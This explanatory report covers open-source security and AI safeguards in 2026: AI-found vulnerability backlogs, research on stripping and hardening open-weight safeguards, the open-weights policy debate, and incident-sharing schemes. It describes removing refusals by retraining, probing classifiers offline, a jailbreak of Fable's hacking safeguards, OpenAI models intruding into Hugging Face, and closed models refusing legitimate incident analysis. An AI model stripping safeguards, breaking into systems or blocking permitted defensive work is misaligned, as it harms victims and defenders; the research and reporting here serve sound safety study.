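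The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) found Anthropic's figures hard to trust. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he thought there was "something fishy" about how few flaws had patches, and called Anthropic's refusal to release details a big problem. Two months after Anthropic announced its model's new abilities, the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, counted only 27 of 1,611 entries with published details.

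Anthropic has a good reason not to publish details of unfixed flaws, which would help attackers. It does publish a cryptographic hash of each finding, a kind of fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the text. When Anthropic later releases the details, outsiders can check that they match the original record. The hash doesn't prove that the flaw is real or serious, so outsiders still have to take the totals on trust. But by November the dashboard listed dozens of named flaws, including one in OpenSSL, so independent researchers have a sample to check.

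A patch in the original project doesn't protect anyone who hasn't installed it. Anthropic warns about this on its dashboard, and JPMorganChase's security chief, Pat Opet, wants the industry to measure success by patches installed instead of published. Neither Anthropic's dashboard nor the Patch the Planet total includes installations.

### One channel for reports

Akrites is meant to reduce the duplicate reports that Torvalds complained about. The Linux Foundation (2026) launched it on 25 June with about 20 companies and organisations, including Anthropic, AWS, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, the Rust Foundation and two banks, Citi and JPMorganChase. Members send their reports to a shared response team instead of reporting separately on the same package. The team removes duplicates, checks the rest and works with the maintainers on fixes. To prevent leaks, only the people assigned to a case can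 read its report, according to The Decoder's *Linux Foundation and 20 tech giants launch Akrites to fix open-source flaws*.

According to Help Net Security's *Critical open-source projects get a new security framework* (2026), Alpha-Omega pays for improvements, OpenSSF develops tools and standards, and the newer Akrites handles individual flaws before they become public. Organisations can join Akrites if they contribute engineers or money. Its seed funding comes from Alpha-Omega, which gets its money from many of the same companies, so the funding isn't necessarily an additional donation.

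The plan has worried some open-source developers. One wrote on a security mailing list in July that Akrites would declare itself "maintainer of last resort" for projects that didn't fix flaws fast enough. David A. Wheeler, who has worked on security for the Linux Foundation, replied in *Some Changes to GNOME Security Tracking* (2026) that this was wrong. He pointed to the launch announcement, which reserves that role for critical packages with no active maintainer. In all other cases, fixes go back to the project on its maintainers' terms. The rule is reasonable, but Akrites will have to decide whether a volunteer who takes two months to answer an email is inactive or just busy.

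It is too early to judge Akrites's results. Poireault (2026), in *Linux Foundation's Akrites to Go Live in September*, wrote in August that it would start accepting reports in September. If it works, it should save maintainers a lot of reading. It will speed up repairs only if members also send engineers who can write patches, as Microsoft, Ericsson and Vodafone have promised in general terms.

### A burden the donors helped create

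Anthropic, Google and OpenAI sell the kind of model that people use to find flaws, and they are now paying to help maintainers handle the resulting reports. Critics can fairly say that the companies are fixing part of a problem they created and presenting it as a gift. The donors don't really deny the connection. Stormy Peters of AWS said in the March announcement that "the same advanced models creating these challenges can also solve them". The companies may also profit, since their security products become more attractive as the number of known flaws grows.

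The best reply is that AI companies didn't put most of these flaws in the software. OpenAI's models found one that had been in the operating system OpenBSD for 23 years. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within six to twelve months, and said some might release them without safeguards. If that is right, attackers will soon find the same flaws, so maintainers are better off hearing about them first.

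During safety tests, OpenAI found a flaw in Firefox, and Mozilla patched it two days before Pwn2Own Berlin, a contest in which hackers win prizes for breaking into software. OpenAI says the patch led five of the six registered Firefox entries to withdraw. If so, several teams had probably found the flaw independently, and attackers could have done the same. OpenAI probably didn't invent the withdrawals, since the contest's organisers could contradict it.

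Maintainers gain nothing from reports of flaws that don't exist, and such reports drove cURL to end its bug bounty. AI companies can't stop every careless user from sending them, and some of those users run open-weight models that no company controls. But companies that earn money from AI tools have a stronger duty to help pay for sorting real reports from false ones than, say, a bank that only uses the open-source software.

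The reply also leaves open how much the companies should pay. Suppose a skilled engineer costs $200,000 a year and works 220 days. The $12.5 million from March would buy 13,750 days of work:

$12,500,000 ÷ $200,000 × 220 = 13,750 days

The grants would pay for about three days of work on each of the 4,458 flaws that Anthropic had reported and nobody was known to have fixed by November. That might be enough for a simple repair by someone who knows the code. But the grants also have to cover false reports, flaws that other companies and researchers find, and Alpha-Omega's and OpenSSF's other plans for the money. At best, they look adequate for the backlog from Anthropic, just one of the donors, and that backlog is growing.

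Companies could reduce the burden on maintainers without giving more money, because they decide how fast to send reports, whether to check them first and whether to include a patch. Patch the Planet checks reports and writes many of the patches. The Atlantic Council asks AI companies for restraint in their work on open-source projects and more openness about their experiments, and wants more money to go to funds that already know the maintainers. Slowing down is also risky, because a flaw that Anthropic keeps in its queue remains in the software. By November its reviewers had confirmed thousands of flaws that it had not passed on, although some were duplicates. Maintainers can't protect users from a flaw they haven't heard about, so the most serious ones should still reach them at once, preferably with a patch.

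## What can shared safeguards not do once model weights are public?

A safeguard for an open-weight model works only if whoever runs the model keeps it switched on. The tenants' charity can put a filter around its chatbot, but anyone else who downloads the same model can run it just as well without the filter. Casper and colleagues think filters are worth releasing alongside open weights, but they call these filters trivial to disable.

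A company that hosts open-weight models can keep a filter on for every customer and update it overnight. But customers who dislike the filter can switch to another host or run the model themselves.

Updates also work only if the people running the model install them. Suppose the maker of the charity's model discovers that the model gives dangerous advice to suicidal users and publishes corrected weights. The charity has to hear about the new version, download it, and rerun its safety tests. Before testing, it also has to repeat its extra training on old advice letters, because that training changed only the old weights. The maker can't make the charity do any of this, and probably doesn't know that the charity has a copy. The charity could set its server to fetch new versions automatically, but it would then lose protection from unexpected changes, one of the attractions of open weights.

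Shared classifiers have this problem too, since Shieldstral and gpt-oss-safeguard are themselves open-weight models. If Mistral fixed a blind spot in Shieldstral, every old copy would still have it.

### Careful, careless and malicious users

Shared tools help careful developers most. These developers want their product to be safe, so a filter, a set of test questions or a notice about a faulty version saves them work. Their main limits are the tools' accuracy and their own lack of staff.

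Careless developers mean no harm, but they may weaken a model's refusals by retraining it and not notice because they never test it again. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found that training open-weight models on harmless data made them more willing to answer harmful requests, with little loss of general ability. Shared tools can help careless developers if the tools work by default, since tools that developers have to find and set up themselves will mostly reach the careful ones. For example, a model could come with a filter already connected, or training software could automatically rerun a safety test at the end.

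People who want to misuse a model can remove its safeguards. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have retrained to disable safeguards. They also report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. Licences that prohibit misuse are hard to enforce. *Beyond the Binary* cites allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence forbids. Sites such as Hugging Face can take down models that break their rules, but they struggle to find them all. Researchers have worked out family trees of models from the weights alone, which could help a site recognise altered copies of a model it has banned.

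Shared tools can still protect the people abusers target. OpenAI's classifier for new abuse images, for instance, can help a platform find such images no matter which model produced them. The platform runs the classifier, so the abuser can't switch it off. The same is true of the rules that Bluesky applies with Osprey.

### Training a model to resist changes

Since users can remove a filter, researchers have tried to put protection into the weights themselves. One approach is to train a finished model further to make its refusals hard to undo. Researchers often measure such a defence by how many steps of retraining it withstands, where each step adjusts the weights after the model processes a small batch of examples. According to Casper and colleagues, people who propose these defences often report that they withstand thousands or tens of thousands of steps, but when other researchers test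 them, the best last only several hundred.

Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench to test such defences on equal terms. They tried nine kinds of modification on 21 open-weight models, five of which had published defences, with 40 settings for each combination. A grading model scored the replies to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for specific and convincing help. They considered only modified models that kept at least 90% of their original score on a general knowledge test, because a model too damaged to be useful is less of a threat.

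All 21 models scored above 0.74 in their worst case. The most resistant of the five defences lowered the worst score by 0.12, but it also damaged the model more than most developers would accept. Before any attack, the defended model scored 0.18 on the knowledge test, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended one.

The defences did better against a weaker attack that used little retraining and mostly harmless data. After the researchers tuned one defence for this attack, it cut the harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 on one model, but only to 0.41 on another. A careless developer with a few bad examples in their training data might do something similar by accident, so these defences could be useful even if they don't stop a determined abuser. Most of the models in the study were small, with up to 8 billion parameters, but two larger ones were about as easy to modify.

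### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Users can't prompt a model to reveal something it never learned. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Deep Ignorance* by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text without material relevant to biological weapons.

Their software first searched each document for terms from a list of warning words. The strict version removed every document with at least two of them, or 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of training. Many of these were harmless. In a milder version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents in the final phase and restored some. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training, and the researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

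Multiple-choice tests can make a model seem to know more than it does. O'Brien and colleagues used a public set of four-choice questions about weapons-related biology and found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46%. They therefore removed the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also ran a version in which the model couldn't compare the answers, and the filtered models did no better than chance.

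The researchers then retrained the filtered models on text about the missing topics, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words). Filtering withstood more than ten times as much of this retraining as defences added after training. Harmless retraining on Wikipedia text quickly defeated the added defences but did not give the filtered models the missing knowledge. Filtering could therefore guard against careless developers as well as malicious ones.

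The 10,000 steps took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, which many people could afford to rent. Finding the right text may be harder, and Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much of an obstacle that is.

Filtering failed when the researchers gave the model the missing information. Filtered models did well on a test of 1,000 questions, each with a passage containing the answer. A model connected to a search engine could find such passages. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person could also find them with the same search engine, so the model might add little. One of the added defences stopped models from using the passages, and it worked well in combination with filtering. But retraining the model and then supplying the passages defeated every defence in the study, including that combination.

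In another experiment, the researchers had a language model rewrite biology texts with false information, hoping that a model trained on them would be even harder to retrain. Instead, the false texts often raised the filtered models' test scores. The researchers suspect the texts made the models familiar enough with biology to guess better.

OpenAI tried a version of filtering on gpt-oss and found it ineffective, according to Casper and colleagues. Their survey concludes that filtering works best for whole fields of science or engineering, and that it doesn't reliably prevent toxic language or make a model refuse harmful requests. It would therefore do little about the threats and self-harm that worry the charity. Casper helped write *Deep Ignorance* and *TamperBench* as well as the survey, so the three are not independent confirmations.

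O'Brien and colleagues published their models, data and filtering code, which makes the method a shared safety tool. But only developers who train models from scratch can use it, so the charity has to accept whatever the maker of its model left in the training data.

### Modules that a developer can delete

Filtering forces a developer to choose one set of knowledge for everyone. A company that wanted to include virology in the model for approved laboratories but not in the public version would have to train two models. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a cheaper method called GRAM. Most of the researchers work at the company AE Studio, and two work at Anthropic, which also provided computing power for the largest experiments.

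GRAM adds small modules to a model's layers, one for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on a virology paper, the virology module always changes, but the shared part of the model changes only some of the time (half the time in the main experiment), so knowledge of virology builds up mostly in the module. During training on general text, the method sometimes switches on a module at random so the shared part learns to work with or without it. A developer can later switch off or delete the virology module.

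Roland and colleagues measure what remains by comparing the resulting model with an ordinary model trained on everything. They find the point in the ordinary model's training at which it predicted text on a subject as well as the resulting model does. If that point came 60% of the way through training, the score is 0.60. Kept subjects should score close to 1 and deleted ones as low as possible. Much of the skill of predicting a virology paper is ordinary English, so a score of 0.60 doesn't mean that the model kept 60% of the dangerous facts.

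| | Separate filtered models | GRAM |
|---|---|---|
| Children's stories, general topics (should be high) | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Children's stories, special topics kept (should be high) | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Children's stories, one deleted topic (should be low) | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Technical subjects deleted, half the data unlabelled (should be low) | 0.85 | 0.60 |

The first three rows come from a small test with invented stories. The last comes from models with 800 million parameters, trained on web text, code and scientific papers. The special subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. When every document had a correct label, GRAM and filtering performed about equally well, but training five filtered models took five times as much compute. A simpler method, which trains small add-ons after the main model is trained, also did about as well under these conditions.

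The result with missing labels matters more in practice, because nobody can label hundreds of millions of documents without mistakes. An ordinary filter lets an unlabelled virology paper into the training data, and the whole model learns from it. With GRAM, the virology module already specialises in such text, so it seems to absorb most of what the model learns from the paper. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reports direct evidence of this in a related method, where unlabelled examples of a subject mainly changed the parameters set aside for that subject.

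Before releasing a model's weights, the developer would have to delete the sensitive modules, since anyone who received them could switch them on. Roland and colleagues suggest this use but didn't test it against a serious attack. They tried to restore the deleted knowledge by retraining on about half a million tokens, roughly 1/600 of what O'Brien and colleagues used, and they expect that more retraining would bring some of it back.

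The models were also small. Deletion worked better as size increased from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, but the team trained the two largest sizes only once, and gpt-oss-120b is more than twenty times larger than the largest. Neither GRAM nor the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* has been tested on a model that was then trained as a chatbot, so it is uncertain how well they would work in a finished product.

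Cybersecurity may be the hardest subject for both methods. Repairing a flaw takes much of the same knowledge as exploiting it, so a model without that knowledge would also be less useful to open-source maintainers.

### Testing the modified model

A developer can also estimate how much damage a modified version of its model could do before deciding whether to release the weights. OpenAI did this before it released gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the model was retrained to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, and allowed to browse the web in the biology tests. The modified versions did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which was below the level of danger OpenAI classes as "High".

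OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) adds that another open-weight model already scored about as well on most biology tests. This is a reasonable argument for one release but less reassuring as a general rule. If every developer compares its model with the latest open one, open models can become much more dangerous through a series of small steps that each look unimportant.

OpenAI ran the tests and made the decision itself, so outsiders have to trust its judgment. Still, Casper and colleagues know of no other leading open-weight model whose developer reported testing maliciously retrained versions before release.

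A result of this kind can also go out of date. If someone discovers a better way to retrain gpt-oss, OpenAI can repeat the test but can't recall the model. An open release therefore needs a wider margin of safety than a closed one, where the company can respond to a bad result later. A developer in doubt can first give a small group access and watch how they use the model, an approach Casper and colleagues call staged deployment.

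### The letter and Anthropic's reply

These limits became a political question in July 2026. The Chinese company Moonshot AI had released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that rivalled those of Anthropic and OpenAI, and American officials were considering how to respond. On 24 July, technology companies argued against restrictions in an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Simon Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories, including Nvidia, Amazon and, later, OpenAI.

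The signatories admit that developers lose control of weights after releasing them, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they argue that openness can make AI safer because many more people can examine an open model, find its weaknesses and build safeguards, whereas a closed model can fail in ways outsiders can't see. They add that defenders need models about as good as the attackers'. The letter asks policymakers to pay for shared datasets, tools and evaluation frameworks, give start-ups and researchers more computing power, and avoid "premature restrictions".

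Anthropic hadn't signed the letter, and on 27 July it published a reply by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. He opposed a ban and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. But he rejected two claims he read in the letter, that open weights "necessarily" make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely.

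The signatories had made a slightly weaker claim, that openness "may be one of the most important paths to AI safety and security". The two sides therefore disagree about what is likely, and by less than the exchange suggests. Both also have money at stake, and critics accused Anthropic of trying to hold back competitors.

Amodei's main example is biology. He fears that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using materials that are easy to get. Defenders with the same model would still be at a disadvantage, because developing a vaccine, manufacturing it and delivering it to millions of people would take years.

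Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants governments to require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, before release. Smaller models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. The tests would cover hacking, biology and whether a model behaves as its developers intend. He says they would have to be worldwide to work, so China would have to take part. He calls the modular training by AE Studio and Anthropic a promising way to make open models safer. Shepard and Eastland report in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing* that Senator Mark Warner had called for mandatory tests of the most advanced models the week before.

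### What evidence could settle

The claim about safeguards can already be partly tested. Hossain and colleagues could examine 21 models and share their software because the weights were public, which supports the signatories' view. But they found that the safeguards in those models fail, and this supports Amodei's. So openness seems to help people study safeguards, but so far it hasn't produced any that survive a determined attack. The next step would be to count the defences outsiders have built with open weights and ask other researchers to attack them.

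The shared evaluation frameworks in the letter would be useful whoever is right. Casper and colleagues found little software for testing modified models, and mandatory tests would depend on such software.

Defense against hacking depends heavily on how long defenders have before attackers get equally good tools. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that recent open models matched closed ones released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. Defenders with early access to closed models can use that time to fix flaws, but the backlog in open-source projects suggests that it is often too short.

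The Hugging Face intrusion is evidence that open weights can also help defenders, who used an open-weight model to investigate it. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) points out that the company behind the intrusion, which keeps its models closed, had reduced their safeguards, so the attacking models were less restricted than the defenders' tools. One incident can't show whether attackers or defenders gain more overall, but researchers could track how quickly people patch and exploit flaws after each major open release. It would be hard to separate one model's effect from other changes at the same time.

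Governments can test an open model without the developer's permission. The British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3 and found it well behind the leading American models at hacking, The Decoder reported. Its safeguards didn't stop it from helping with attacks. But once a model's weights are public, a bad test result can't stop the release. Testing a model before release requires the developer's cooperation or a law.

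Amodei says that such tests should decide questions like the one about biology. The tests could measure how much a model helps with harmless tasks that resemble parts of an attack, and they should include retrained versions of the model with access to a search engine. They can't show how fast a country would produce a vaccine, so that part of his argument will have to rest on evidence from past epidemics and on judgment.

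Even complete evidence wouldn't determine how much extra risk is acceptable in return for cheaper AI, more competition and control over one's own data. Any threshold for mandatory testing depends on that judgment, and Mishcon de Reya argues that AI companies shouldn't set the threshold alone.

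## What do large companies keep back?

Companies that give away classifiers and test software withhold other safety material, including some that open-source developers could use. They most often give safety as the reason, but law, privacy and competition also matter, and a company can have several of these reasons for a single refusal.

Looking at whom a company turns away is one way to separate its reasons for keeping something back. If it worries only about misuse, it can share a dangerous file with a rival that will guard it well, but not with the public. If it worries about competition, it will refuse the rival but may still help a university. Privacy is a reason to refuse both the rival and the university, because chatbot users didn't agree to let either read their conversations.

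| Material | Main reason for withholding it | Other reasons | What open-source developers can get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test questions about weapons | Safety | Law, and keeping the questions out of training data | Public questions on less sensitive knowledge |
| Classifiers trained on dangerous material | Safety | Competition | Published methods and general classifiers |
| Fingerprints of child abuse images | Safety | Law and victims' privacy | Free matching software, and the lists after approval |
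| Details of successful attacks | Safety | Reputation and legal liability | Known attacks, in tools such as garak |
| Users' conversations | Privacy | Law and competition | Small public collections such as ToxicChat |
| Training methods and data | Competition | Sometimes safety | Whatever the company puts in papers and model cards |

### Weapons questions and classifiers

The answer key to a serious test about biological weapons would be a set of instructions that experts had checked. A beginner could learn from the questions alone which steps are difficult. American export-control law also restricts sharing some technical data about weapons.

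WMDP, the public question set that O'Brien and colleagues used in *Deep Ignorance*, leaves out questions its makers judged too sensitive and covers related knowledge instead. A small developer can run WMDP for free, but a high score is only indirect evidence that a model could help someone build a weapon. For a more direct test, the developer needs an organisation that holds the sensitive questions. Government institutes can run such a test without sharing the questions, as the British and American ones could when they tested Kimi K3.

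Classifiers that detect dangerous answers are harder to share safely, because someone who has a copy can try thousands of wordings in private until one gets past the classifier, with no provider to notice and close the account. The same is true of Llama Guard, which Meta gives away, but missing an insult does much less damage than missing instructions for making a weapon.

In 2025, Anthropic published the method behind its Constitutional Classifiers, which screen for help with weapons, but kept the trained classifiers. In this method, a language model writes training examples from a list of permitted and forbidden content. Other developers can copy it without collecting real weapons recipes, though they have to pay to repeat the work. Keeping the classifiers also helps Anthropic commercially, since built-in protection is one reason to buy a closed model. Outsiders can't easily tell how much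 this influenced the decision. They also can't inspect the classifiers to see how often they block innocent questions, such as a biology student's.

### Fingerprints of abuse images

Platforms recognise known images of child sexual abuse by their fingerprints, short codes that software computes from the pictures. The code changes only slightly when someone resizes or recompresses the picture. PDQ, which Meta released as open source in 2019, produces a code of 256 ones and zeros. Meta recommends treating two images as a match if their codes differ in 31 places or fewer. The codes of unrelated images differ in about 128 places on average, so accidental matches are rare.

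PDQ is free, but the lists of fingerprints are not public. Clearing houses such as NCMEC give them to approved organisations. An offender with a list could alter a picture until its fingerprint differed from the listed one in more than 31 places, and check the result before uploading it.

The lists could also harm victims. In 2021 the computer scientist Anish Athalye trained a neural network to reconstruct images from fingerprints made with PhotoDNA, an older system from Microsoft. The results were blurry but sometimes recognisable. Competition is only a small part of why access to the lists is restricted, because the clearing houses serve many rival platforms. Small platforms must spend time applying for access and showing that they can handle the reports.

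### Attacks, conversations and trade secrets

A company that learns of a successful jailbreak has good reason to keep the wording secret while it works on a fix. But the same wording may work on other companies' models, and their developers need to know about it. MIT's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* describes why such warnings often don't reach them. Even experienced researchers often don't know where to send a report. Companies ask for different information and have different rules about what they may pass on, so someone who has reported a jailbreak to one developer must start again with the next. Many jailbreaks are posted on social media instead.

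The usual practice of publishing a flaw after fixing it doesn't work well for open-weight models, because people keep using old copies. If the developer stays silent, people like the charity's team won't know about the problem, but publishing gives everyone the attack. Privately warning those who run the model would be better, but the developer seldom knows who they are.

Conversations with real users would make excellent test material, since users misspell words, switch languages and get angry in ways that invented prompts rarely capture. But removing names doesn't make these conversations safe to publish. In 2006 the internet company AOL released about 20 million search queries from some 650,000 users, with numbers in place of names. Within days, The New York Times identified a woman in Georgia from her searches. A tenant who describes an eviction to a chatbot may likewise be identifiable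 from the street, landlord and court date they mention.

Companies can share some of the benefit of their private data by releasing a classifier trained on it while keeping the data itself, as Roblox did with models from its own operations. The data also improves a company's products, so companies have both privacy and financial reasons to keep it.

Trade secrets include the mix of training data and the methods a company uses to make a model refuse requests. American law protects them only while the owner takes reasonable steps to keep them secret, so a company that publishes a method permanently loses the protection. Some of this information would help others build safer models, and competition is usually the simplest explanation for withholding it.

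What a company keeps secret depends partly on what it sells. ITmedia reports that Nvidia publishes the weights, data sets and training methods of its Nemotron models. Most makers of open-weight models disclose less. Nvidia earns its money from chips, which people need to train or run Nemotron. Anthropic sells access to its models, so it would give up far more by publishing the same information about them.

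### What antitrust law forbids

Antitrust law limits cooperation between rivals, and companies sometimes cite it as an obstacle to working together on safety. OpenAI would be sharing technical information about a threat if it told Anthropic about a phrase that defeats filters and how to block it. But if the two companies agreed that neither would release a new model before March, they would be restricting what customers can buy. The law firm Holland & Knight warns in its guide *AI Pacing Agreements* that the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, could apply to an agreement to delay releases even if its purpose is safety. Existing exemptions for joint research offer only partial protection.

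The US antitrust agencies issued a statement in 2014 on sharing information about cyberattacks. According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, the statement treats properly designed exchanges of technical details, such as the signs of an attack and the defences against it, as unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Sharing information about prices, output, customers, costs or strategic plans is much riskier. Some safety information falls between the two. For example, a warning that an unreleased model has become dangerously good at hacking helps other developers but also reveals what a competitor's next product can do.

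Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption so that they could slow development together. Antitrust officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations doubt that the companies need one. Jonathan Kanter, who led antitrust enforcement at the Justice Department under Biden, says the law doesn't prohibit legitimate work on safety and security. Andrew Ferguson, the current chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect the big companies from competitors. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse.

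The companies don't all agree. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said in September that its safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind needed no waiver, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. The same report describes a narrower proposal from Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff that would let companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. A person familiar with the bill told Bloomberg that it had become part of the annual defence bill. Businesses were still debating the question in November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked contributors to *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether existing law was enough.

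None of this gives companies much reason to keep safety tools from open-source developers. A company that posts a classifier for anyone to download hasn't made an agreement with a rival. Sharing only within a small group is more likely to cause legal problems, and Mondaq advises companies to consider whether a collaboration might shut others out.

### The Hugging Face investigation

Companies can also hold back a model's abilities. A hosted model may refuse a task it is able to do, as Hugging Face found when it investigated the July 2026 intrusion.

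Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) reports that the company's monitoring system, which uses language models to sort alerts, detected the intrusion. The security team then had to work through a log of more than 17,000 events to reconstruct the timeline, find out which passwords and access keys the intruder had touched, and separate real damage from decoys.

To get an analysis from the closed models, the team had to send them large amounts of the attacker's real commands and code, which triggered the providers' safeguards. Using the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own machines, the team finished in hours work that would normally have taken days. Running the model itself also kept the stolen credentials in the log inside the company. Hugging Face advises other organisations to choose and check such a model before they need one. It also says that the case is "not an argument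 against safety measures on hosted models", and that it was sharing its experience with the providers.

The first account didn't name the closed models. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a longer account, published on 27 July, identified them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The longer account said they had "refused a large part of that work", so they presumably did some of it. Forlini's article doesn't include a reply from Anthropic. OpenAI, whose models had carried out the intrusion, promised a technical report and brought in two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to assess how its models had behaved (OpenAI, 2026). These steps address the cause of the incident but don't explain the refusals.

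In June the Trump administration used export controls to block distribution of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after reports that someone had got past Fable's safeguards on hacking (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). That gave Anthropic an obvious reason to make its safeguards strict, although the company hasn't confirmed that this is why its models refused. Blocking only attackers is also technically difficult, because an investigator may send exactly the same code as an attacker, and a filter that reads only the message can't tell them apart. Providers can check identities instead, as the restricted cyber programmes do, but an organisation under attack can't wait long for approval.

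Some people drew stronger conclusions from the case than Hugging Face's disclosure did. The company's chief executive, Clem Delangue, whose business depends on open models, told Forlini that closed models were dangerous to rely on during an attack. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, used the case to argue against limiting American models on tasks that Chinese ones perform. Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* credits GLM-5.2 with helping to "contain the intrusion". Hugging Face credits the model with the analysis, but doesn't mention it when listing the steps that ended the intrusion, such as rebuilding machines and replacing credentials. Nvidia gains when organisations run models on their own hardware, so it has a reason to emphasise the model's role.

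The case shows that safeguards on a closed model can obstruct legitimate defence, and that an open-weight model can be good enough to use instead. It can't show how often this happens. It also doesn't show that GLM-5.2 analyses attacks better than Opus or Fable would with fewer restrictions, because nobody gave all three the same log under equal conditions. Hugging Face also employs engineers who run large models. The tenants' charity has no such engineers and would probably have to hire someone or ask a closed provider for help.

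Researchers could get better evidence by asking several open and closed models to analyse logs from old, resolved incidents. They could count refusals and mistakes, then repeat the test with accounts that providers have approved for security work. If the models rarely refused requests from those accounts, faster approval would solve much of the problem.

### Two ways to share sensitive findings

The Frontier Model Forum runs an information exchange for its members. In March 2025 it announced that all of them (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. These companies compete directly, so their willingness to share such findings with each other suggests that they keep them from the public partly for safety, and not only because of rivalry.

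The Open Secure AI Alliance, which Nvidia and other companies formed after the Hugging Face incident, has proposed SAFE, the Shared AI Findings Exchange. Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia, Red Hat and other members wrote the first draft. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) opened it for comment on 4 August.

| | Frontier Model Forum's exchange | SAFE, as drafted |
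|---|---|---|
| Who may join | Forum members, which are companies that develop frontier models | Developers and deployers of AI, cloud and tool providers, independent researchers, operators of critical infrastructure; governments may observe |
| What members report | Vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities | Incidents such as unauthorised access by an AI system, and some near misses |
| What becomes public | General reports; the shared details stay with members | Preliminary reports when appropriate, and possibly tests, detection rules and guidance |
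| What a small open-source project gets | Nothing directly | Published material, a warning if an incident affects it, and a chance to take part |

Suppose a SAFE member is testing an agent that gets into the charity's server and reads its advice letters. Under the draft described in Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), the company would have to warn the charity as soon as possible, even though the charity is not a member. It would also have to send SAFE a confidential report within four business days, publish a preliminary account within 30 days when appropriate, and describe its repairs within 90 days. Cybersecurity Dive also reports a 72-hour limit for telling customers about a credible exposure of their data. The company would have to report the incident even if its agent had mistaken the server for part of a simulation.

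Members would also keep records of what the agent did, including prompts, permissions and credentials. These records may contain other people's private data, so SAFE could hardly publish them in full. Instead, it plans to look for failures that recur across incidents and recommend controls. A small team would probably benefit more from a detection rule it can install than from lengthy logs.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) gives several uses for incident reports, including preventing repeat incidents, spotting new risks, checking whether safeguards work and estimating risks for insurers. A confidential exchange serves some of these uses better than others. SAFE's staff could look for repeated failures in private, but outside researchers who wanted to check a safeguard would need more detail than a short public summary.

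Reports of near misses, in which an agent tests a boundary and fails to cross it, may be the most valuable. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs points out in Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* that nobody normally publishes them. They are also the easiest cases to hide, because there is no victim to complain.

Nvidia compares SAFE to NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation. American regulators generally waive penalties for pilots who promptly use that system to report an unintentional violation. Axios notes that SAFE offers no comparable protection, so a company's lawyers might advise it to say as little as possible. Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, said there had been little pushback, but Nvidia helped write the proposal. A three-person project that wanted to take part might also struggle to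 meet the four-day deadline.

The larger gap is in membership. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests, don't belong to the alliance. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic absent from Nvidia-led Open Secure AI Alliance* noted in July that Google was missing too. Meta was also absent in October. All four belong to the Forum. Microsoft and Amazon are in both groups and could share lessons between them, but only as far as the Forum's confidentiality rules allow.

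SAFE doesn't appear to have started collecting reports. In early September, the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still listed it as a request for comments. Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026) reported on 9 October that the Linux Foundation was vetting hundreds of companies that wanted to join the alliance. Mark Weatherford, Nvidia's head of cybersecurity policy, admitted that some members would ask whether sharing was good for their business. He also said Nvidia was trying to "get ahead of the conversation" about new AI laws.

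## How does funding give a company influence over shared tools?

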